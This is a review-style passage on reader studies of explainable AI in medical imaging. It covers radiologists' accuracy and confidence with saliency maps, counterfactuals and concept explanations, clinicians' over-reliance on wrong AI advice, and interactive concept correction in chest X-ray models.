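A study of explanations also needs a group that sees the model's predictions without them. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would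 have shown a 6-point gain without revealing that nearly all of it came from the prediction.

### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether counterfactual images help radiologists judge a classifier's predictions. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, for six findings. They saw each prediction once with three gradient-based saliency maps and once with a short looping video, made by Latent Shift, that gradually removed the features behind the prediction. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

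With the video, confidence in true positives was 0.15 points higher on average (p = 0.01), and confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher (p = 0.57). The second result does not show that the videos left confidence in false positives unchanged. Two radiologists rating 120 false positives gives 240 pairs of ratings, and the change had a standard deviation of 1.06. If the ratings were independent, the standard error is

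1.06 / √240 ≈ 0.07,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.17. This includes 0.15, the increase for true positives.

An ideal explanation would raise confidence in true positives and lower it in false positives. The two changes in confidence differed by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the study does not establish that the videos helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.26 points.

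The results for single findings are even less certain. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives, but each figure comes from only 40 pairs of ratings and has a margin of error of roughly 0.3. More films would make the estimates more precise for these two radiologists, but testing whether the results apply to others would require more radiologists.

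The radiologists' comments suggest how such explanations could help. The classifier sometimes mistook a port for a mass. A port is a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, and the video made the error clear by shrinking it. One radiologist also suspected that the model was using a chest tube to predict pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often such observations led the radiologists to reject a prediction.

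### Asking clinicians for their opinion

Many studies ask clinicians what they think of an explanation without having them make a diagnosis. An early example from chest imaging is *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. The clinicians saw heat maps from Grad-CAM and images from LIME, which greys out the regions that mattered least to the prediction. The examples were chest X-rays of children, some showing pneumonia, and CT scans of adults or patients whose age was not specified, some showing COVID-19.

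Nineteen participants preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME, though 13 said the heat map's colours made the scan harder to read. Neither method named a concept. Eleven participants said the explanations had increased their trust in AI, 12 were unsure and three reported no change. These answers are useful for designing a display, but they don't show whether the explanations would improve a diagnosis.

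More recent studies have included concepts but often still measure attitudes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancer with a simulated AI system. Concept explanations made them more willing to adopt the system, but so did the two other kinds of explanation. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared full written reasoning with a plain list of findings. Radiologists rated their confidence about half a point higher with the reasoning, even when the AI only confirmed their own conclusion, but greater confidence helps only when the diagnosis is correct.

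### The evidence on concept-based methods

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. Thirty-seven used heat maps or similar methods, and only six used concept-based ones. The median number of clinicians per study was 10, and the reviewers rated just eight studies at low risk of bias.

Most of the evidence on concept explanations comes from outside chest radiography. In the largest concept-based study, which used ultrasound scans in pregnancy, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of cases. In another study, five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heat maps.

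Three studies of prostate MRI allow a closer comparison. Two tested heat maps and similar explanations, each with ten radiologists. In one, the explanations did not improve lesion detection. In the other, the radiologists rated the explanations poorly, mainly because the explanations marked the wrong places. In the third study, seven radiologists used concept-based explanations, reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. But the third system was also interactive, and the studies used different designs, so the concepts may not account for the whole difference.

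The review's results look less favourable for safety, which here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Two of the six safety studies found that explanations reduced safety. Two others had positive results, both with systems designed to make clinicians deliberate, for example by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

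The review also includes a test in routine care, in which an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia from chest X-rays, along with Grad-CAM heat maps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Correct and wrong advice on chest films

In a randomised experiment in 2022, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with simulated AI advice. The advice was wrong for two of the eight cases, and these two varied between physicians. One group saw a local explanation, a box around the region said to support the advice. The other saw a global explanation, a typical film of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

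| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with an example film |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better accuracy when the advice was correct. The difference was not significant when the advice was wrong, but the experiment had only about a third as many readings with wrong advice as with correct advice. Physicians also accepted both correct and wrong advice more quickly with a box. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

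The type of explanation had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the advice, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

Radiologists had created all the boxes and example films by hand, without using a model. The boxes therefore could not be faithful to a model's computation, yet they led to better diagnoses than the example films did. Improved diagnosis in a reader study is evidence that an explanation is useful, but it can't show that the explanation is faithful.

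### When a sensible explanation supports a wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses heart failure in a patient with pneumonia, with "enlarged heart" as the explanation. The heart is enlarged, and the concept's activation map fits the heart mask. A clinician who checks the explanation will find it correct and may accept the diagnosis, although an enlarged heart does not prove heart failure.

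How much an explanation should increase trust depends on how often wrong predictions come with equally sensible ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanation looks sensible for 90% of correct predictions and 80% of wrong ones. The probability that a prediction with a sensible explanation is correct is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82.

The explanation should barely change the clinician's trust. An explanation that does not look sensible is more informative, because it lowers the probability to 0.67. Chapagai and colleagues' heat maps were of little use here because they fitted the chest about equally well for true and false positives. Radiologists may still find such maps convincing. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heat map boosted confidence by showing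 what the AI saw.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured this risk on chest X-rays. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 suggested findings, 70% of them correct, with a saliency map, a written explanation, both, or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, independently of whether the suggested finding was correct.

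Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions across all cases. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map. If what the text said about the film was also comparatively correct, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than participants who saw no explanation.

Participants nevertheless ranked the text-only system highest. They thought the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made the predictions for both. They also spent longer on each film when given both text and a map, averaging 43.1 seconds compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

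The written explanations described findings in ordinary medical language but did not come from named concepts inside the model. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations closer to a concept bottleneck, using lung nodules on CT. The model predicts attributes such as roundness and edge sharpness and uses them to judge whether a nodule is malignant. Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules: 12 with the prediction alone, 12 with attribute scores added, and 12 with both scores and example images added. The model was wrong on half of the nodules.

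When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate with fuller explanations. When it was wrong, scores and examples together lowered their accuracy, and their confidence in the model tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Five of the six still said the scores had helped them judge malignancy. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only six readers and showed them a single slice instead of the full scan. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under heat-map methods, although the explanations were attributes and prototypes. This placement makes their summary of concept-based methods look more favourable than it otherwise would.

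Clinicians can also over-trust a model that gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ud Din and colleagues cite another mammography experiment, with 92 radiologists, in which heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce this over-reliance.

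Studies that leave out wrong advice cannot show how it affects clinicians. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) recorded how three readers looked at chest X-rays marked with AI boxes, but its main analysis covered only boxes that marked real findings.

### Letting a doctor correct the concepts

With an interactive model, a clinician who disagrees with an explanation can change the concepts behind the diagnosis. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents one for chest X-rays and skin images. It is a prototype network in which every stored example represents a named concept, such as fluid in the lung. As in ProtoPNet, the network uses only the highest similarity for each example.

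A doctor can reject a concept, which sets its similarities to zero, or draw boxes around regions the model should focus on or ignore. The boxes change the similarity S at each position to

Ŝ = A × S,

where A is 1 in a region to focus on, 0 in a region to ignore and 0.2 elsewhere. Suppose a concept has a similarity of 0.9 at the edge of the film and 0.6 in the upper lung. If the doctor draws a focus box around the upper lung, the value at the edge falls to 0.18, and the model uses 0.6 instead. The box does not tell the model which concept is present, so it can also strengthen a wrong concept in the same region unless the doctor rejects that concept.

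Huy and colleagues tested corrections on a tuberculosis dataset with one medical student and one person without medical training. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all diagnostic classes.

| Source of the correction | Type of correction | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 94.4 |
| Non-expert | Boxes | 94.5 |
| Medical student | Boxes | 94.7 |
| Medical student | Rejected concepts | 95.1 |
| Medical student | Both | 94.9 |
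| Dataset's own tuberculosis boxes | Boxes | 94.9 |

The gains are small, and the test measured the model's accuracy, not the user's. The system also prompted users for help only when the probabilities of its two leading diagnoses differed by less than 0.3, so users could not correct its confident errors.

At an earlier stage, a doctor reviewed the 1,400 stored examples and removed irrelevant ones, leaving 1,386. The model's strongest evidence for tuberculosis then fell inside the annotated region on 79.5% of films, up from 60.9%, while macro F1 dropped slightly to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that some of the original accuracy may have come from shortcuts. The review may have made the model more trustworthy, but no practising radiologist tested the corrections on new films.

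Other studies of correction have also measured the model's performance rather than the clinician's. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adjusts the weights of misleading concepts and reports better classification on 1,000 CheXpert films. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulates an ideal clinician by replacing every wrong concept prediction with the correct label. This raised the AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules on CT but by only 0.011 for masses. The simulation assumes that the clinician knows which concepts are wrong, but a real clinician would first have to notice the error, and many readers failed to notice when the AI's advice was wrong.
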